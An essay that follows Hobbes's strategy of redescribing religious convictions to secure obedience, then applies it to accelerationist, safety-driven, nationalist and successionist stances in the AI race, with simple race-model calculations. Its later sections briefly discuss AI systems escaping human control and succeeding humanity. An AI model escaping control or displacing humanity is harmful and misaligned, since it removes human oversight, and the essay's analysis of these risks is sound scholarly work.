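According to Ratio Juris, the principle that Lloyd finds in *Leviathan* tells subjects to obey the sovereign in everything that isn't "repugnant to the laws of God". A Presbyterian could agree and still rebel, if she thought that the king's orders broke God's laws. Hobbes therefore had to redescribe what those laws require. The argument runs roughly as follows:

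1. A Christian must do her duty to God, whatever it costs her.
2. She can't learn that duty from a new prophet. By the test in Deuteronomy, a true prophet must work miracles as well as teach the established religion, and Hobbes says that miracles have ceased. Scripture has to be enough.
3. Christians disagree about what Scripture means, and they will fight if each acts on a private reading. Since she demands that others submit to a judge, she must submit to one too.
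4. The proper judge is the sovereign, whom everyone already has a duty to obey.
5. Her duty to God is therefore to profess and act as the sovereign directs. Her inner faith remains her own, because no command can give it or take it away.

Hobbes accepted the consequence that if a king orders Christians to worship a false god, they should do so outwardly and keep their faith to themselves. He cited Naaman, a Syrian commander in the Old Testament, whom God pardoned for bowing before an idol. He made an exception for missionaries, who should accept martyrdom without fighting back.

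The fourth step is the weakest. A Presbyterian may agree that Christians need a judge and still want it to be a church assembly. Hobbes answered that a church with power over salvation would be a second government, but this is a political reason, and she puts God before politics. His scriptural reason was more likely to move her. In chapter 40 of *Leviathan*, he argued that Moses and later the kings of Judah had held religious as well as civil authority.

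Redescription doesn't require the believer to value her faith any less. Suppose again that her faith is worth 1,000 to her and her life is worth 1, and that the king will kill her unless she renounces her faith in public. The threat failed because she thought obeying meant abandoning her faith. Now let q be the probability she assigns to Hobbes being right about her duty.

If Hobbes claims only that God *permits* her to obey, refusing is still safe for her soul and is worth 1,000. Obeying is worth 1,000q + 1, so she will obey only if q is above 0.999. But if he claims that God *requires* her to obey, refusing might be the sin, so it is worth only 1,000(1 − q), and she will obey if q is above about one half. A believer who gave her faith lexical priority would need complete certainty to act on a permission, but only an even chance to act on a requirement.

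Naaman's pardon only permitted obedience, so it could reassure people who wanted to obey but probably wouldn't have persuaded a determined martyr. Hobbes needed a stronger claim, so he argued that nobody can be saved without obeying the sovereign.

### The kingdom of God

Hobbes used the same method on one of the most politically dangerous religious ideas of his time, the belief that Christ's kingdom was near. In the 1640s, preachers told Parliament that the last days had come. The Fifth Monarchy Men, a religious sect, took their name from a prophecy in the Book of Daniel in which four monarchies fall before an everlasting one begins. They welcomed the king's execution as a sign that this kingdom was coming.

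*Tempering Apocalyptic Ideals* (Jones, 2022) argues that Hobbes adopted the ideal of a perfect kingdom rather than telling people to give it up, because he understood how powerful it was. Hobbes distinguished two kingdoms of God. In the *prophetic* kingdom, God rules a chosen people through a covenant. This kingdom existed in ancient Israel until the people chose Saul as king, and it will return only when Christ does. Christians still pray for it in the Lord's Prayer ("Thy kingdom come"), so it can't have come yet. In the *natural* kingdom, God rules through the laws of reason, and the sovereign interprets them.

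For Hobbes, then, God's present kingdom is the ordinary state that people already live in, so anyone who rebels to bring God's kingdom closer is attacking the only one that exists. Christ will bring the future kingdom without help, and until then his followers should live in what Hobbes called "quiet waiting".

Jones thinks Hobbes feared the disappointment that follows hopes of perfection. Many English Protestants had expected James I to destroy the Antichrist, by which they meant the papacy. Under his son Charles, some began to suspect that the Church of England was the Antichrist. Each new government fell short, which gave people a reason to overthrow it too. A kingdom that promises only security is much less likely to disappoint.

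But Hobbes kept the name of the ideal and gave up most of its content. The ruler of his kingdom of God may order people to worship other gods. He may also kill an innocent man, as King David did when he wanted Uriah's wife, and the man's family could not call it an injustice to the victim. Jones notes that some people find it blasphemous to call such a state God's kingdom. Someone who had hoped for perfect justice would get the existing government, renamed as God's kingdom. A redescription of an ideal can persuade people only if they still recognize in it what they valued.

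### Education and jihad

Even a convincing argument persuades only those who understand it, and the next generation has to learn it again. Hobbes wanted the universities to teach his doctrine to future preachers and gentlemen, who would pass it on to everyone else. He recommended *Leviathan* as the textbook. Lloyd told Marshall that Hobbes meant the book's last part to prevent backsliding by exposing the "unsavory origins" of the old doctrines.

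Hobbes thought a rebellion needs discontent, hope of success and a belief that the cause is just. No government can remove all discontent, and an army can remove the hope of success only while it stays loyal. Education addresses the belief that the cause is just. Hobbes compared the minds of common people to clean paper, ready for whatever the public authority printed on them, unless someone had scribbled on them first. In a passage that Plata Pineda quotes, Lloyd says this education involves "inculcation", or socialization, as well as explaining ideas.

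Maryam Qudrat argues in Lloyd's collection *Hobbes Today* (2013) that this kind of education defeats itself. People who have learned only to defer don't understand why their government deserves support, so they won't defend it in a crisis, and a charismatic preacher can easily turn them against it.

Her example is Afghanistan under the Taliban, who took power in the 1990s after a civil war that she compares to the state of nature. They closed schools or taught their own doctrine in them, and they enforced order. But when the United States and its allies invaded in 2001, many Afghans helped overthrow them. The Taliban then recruited uncritical followers against the new government by telling them that God required them to defend their country. Qudrat concludes that a ruler can train people to be loyal but can't control whom they will be loyal to.

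Qudrat also shows that people can use redescription to start wars. The medieval scholar Ibn Taymiyya wanted Muslims to fight for Egypt's rulers against the Mongols, but the Mongol rulers had converted to Islam. He argued that they were apostates because they had kept some of their tribal law, so war against them was legitimate. Qudrat thinks Hobbes was too trusting that rulers would interpret scripture for the good of the state and not for their own power.

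The Taliban's fall in 2001 is a weaker counterexample than Lloyd suggests. On her reading, Hobbes promised a state that could be destroyed only "by foreign war", and a foreign war destroyed the Taliban's state. The Taliban also returned to power in 2021, so their followers' loyalty lasted longer than we would expect from her argument. But their return supports her other point, because the governments that replaced them never won that loyalty.

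Qudrat proposes that publicly funded universities, free of government control, teach religion through open debate. Only scholars with a university qualification could become religious leaders, and local communities would elect them. This might produce citizens who understand why they support their government, but it might also produce new sects, as Hobbes thought had happened when the English began to interpret the Bible for themselves. Whoever awards the qualifications would still have some control over doctrine.

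### Tricks and censors

Believers may notice that Hobbes always finds support in Scripture for obeying the existing sovereign, whatever its policies. Lloyd says he set out to show this. In 1662 Hobbes told Charles II that he had examined the doctrine of Christ's kingdom because ministers were using it to justify rebellion. A Presbyterian who knew this might well suspect that Hobbes had shaped his interpretation to secure obedience.

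Hobbes's motive doesn't make his reading of the Bible wrong, and a believer could check it for herself. But she would have good reason to distrust someone who would have reached the same conclusion whatever the Bible said. An honest redescription has to allow that the text may not support it. Lloyd accepts this in the case of Islam. She told Marshall that it makes sense to try to turn violent believers against violence with their own religious sources, and to try to reform the teaching in some religious schools. But she also said that nobody can know in advance whether the Qur'an supports political obedience in the way Hobbes thought the Bible did.

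According to Lloyd's introduction to the collection, Abizadeh finds a related puzzle in *Leviathan*. Hobbes advises the state to make itself look almost all-powerful, but he also tells his readers that this power is partly an illusion. Abizadeh thinks Hobbes did this on purpose, because readers who see how fragile a government is will be more afraid of losing it. That could work on people who fear anarchy, but someone who thinks obedience will damn her fears damnation more.

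Another danger is that an authority strong enough to settle doctrine can also silence its critics. Ratio Juris calls Hobbes's solution illiberal, and quotes Lloyd as saying that Hobbes wanted to bring his readers to "a single comprehensive doctrine" and enforce it with state power. In her interview with Marshall, Lloyd described a milder solution, in which people can go on disagreeing about religion and politics as long as they all accept an arbiter's decisions. She recalled that her teacher, the philosopher John Rawls, had wondered aloud whether Hobbes was the first "political liberal".

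The milder version is more attractive, but the arbiter in *Leviathan* also controls the universities, so it can teach people that its decisions are right. Hobbes would answer that even a bad ruler is better than a civil war. This is reasonable if people can survive the ruler's mistakes. It is much less reassuring if one authority decides which AI systems are safe, because a single mistake could be fatal and the people who might have caught it would have learned not to argue.

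### Redescribing the convictions in the AI race

Hobbes could appeal to a Bible that all his readers accepted and a sovereign who was supposed to rule them all. The competitors in the AI race share neither, so each conviction needs its own argument:

| Conviction | Redescription |
|---|---|
| **Accelerationist** | You want life and intelligence to flourish for as long as possible. A pause would postpone that, but a catastrophe would end it. Getting safely through the most dangerous stage is part of making progress. |
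| **Safety-driven** | You joined the race so that the first very powerful AI would be safe, whoever built it. If your presence makes your rivals careless, you are helping to cause the disaster you wanted to prevent. |
| **Civilizational** | You want your nation to win. An AI that nobody controls won't serve your nation or any other, so building it first would not be a victory. |

The first argument is strongest for accelerationists with the grandest hopes. If progress could continue for a million years, a year's delay would lose about a millionth of it. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of permanent collapse by more than one in a million. For someone who counts only people alive today, the threshold is one percentage point by Riggs's figures, which is 10,000 times as high.

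An accelerationist can use the same arithmetic to argue against a pause. If a pause had a one per cent chance of becoming a permanent ban, the expected loss would be one per cent of the future, far more than would be lost by a year's delay. The argument also won't persuade people who think that a pause wouldn't reduce the risk, or who believe that blocking progress is wrong whatever the consequences.

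Redescription fails most seriously with someone who welcomes AI as humanity's successor. He can agree that the end of intelligence would be terrible but deny that human extinction would bring it about. The best remaining argument is that not every AI would be a worthy successor. A system without consciousness, or one that spent eternity on something pointless, wouldn't carry on what he values, so he has a reason to be careful about what replaces us.

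The race model shows how much that might help. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and give disaster a value of 0.9 because they expect AI to take over from humanity. The chance of disaster is then 89 per cent. If they came to believe that only half of the AIs that might escape control would be worthy successors, and the rest worthless, the value would fall to 0.45 and the chance of disaster to 65 per cent. That is still higher than the 56 per cent for teams that see no good in disaster. If the teams later became confident that their AI was conscious and wise, the argument would give them no reason to keep humanity alive. A successionist who thinks that any powerful intelligence is good enough has no reason to accept even the first step of the argument.

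Safety advocates already accept the values in the redescription aimed at them, but they dispute a prediction about how rivals will respond. Amodei, for example, admits that leading speeds up the whole field but still thinks a careful company does more good than harm. A company that profits from racing may also find it easy to believe that its racing helps.

Hobbes would have taken the decision away from the company. Lloyd's reciprocity theorem gives a safety-driven company a reason to agree, since the company wouldn't let a rival be the only judge of whether the rival's own racing makes the world safer. But no judge yet has authority over all the competitors. Until one does, the argument will most influence the most conscientious companies, and if they withdraw, the less conscientious ones will be left racing.

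The argument aimed at nationalists redefines winning as building the AI first and keeping control of it. Suppose a careful country has a 50 per cent chance of building the AI first and, if it does, a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. Its chance of winning is then 45 per cent. Racing raises its chance of being first to 70 per cent but also raises its risk of losing control to 40 per cent, so its chance of winning falls to 42 per cent. An official who wants his country to win should therefore choose care.

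But an official may care more about stopping the rival. If the rival takes care in either case, with the same 10 per cent risk, racing cuts the rival's chance of a real victory from 45 to 27 per cent. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, care is the better choice only if enmity is below about 1.17. The argument could thus persuade an official who would just barely rather die than lose, but not one who hates the rival much more than that. It also would not persuade an official who is sure that his own engineers can control whatever they build.

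### Testing a redescription

The experiments on sacred values offer some indirect support for Hobbes's method, because committed people were often open to exchanges in kind. But the researchers either changed the deal or asked people to look for exceptions. They didn't keep the proposal the same and change only how people understood their values.

Researchers could test redescription directly by asking accelerationists and safety advocates whether they support the same six-month pause. Half of each group, chosen at random, would read that the pause protects long-term progress, and the other half would read that it prevents a disaster. If redescription works, accelerationists should be more willing to support the pause after reading about progress, and safety advocates after reading about disaster. The researchers could then tell some of the accelerationists that a group campaigning against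 AI wrote the argument about progress. If those accelerationists stopped supporting the pause, they had probably accepted the argument only because they trusted whoever they thought was making it.
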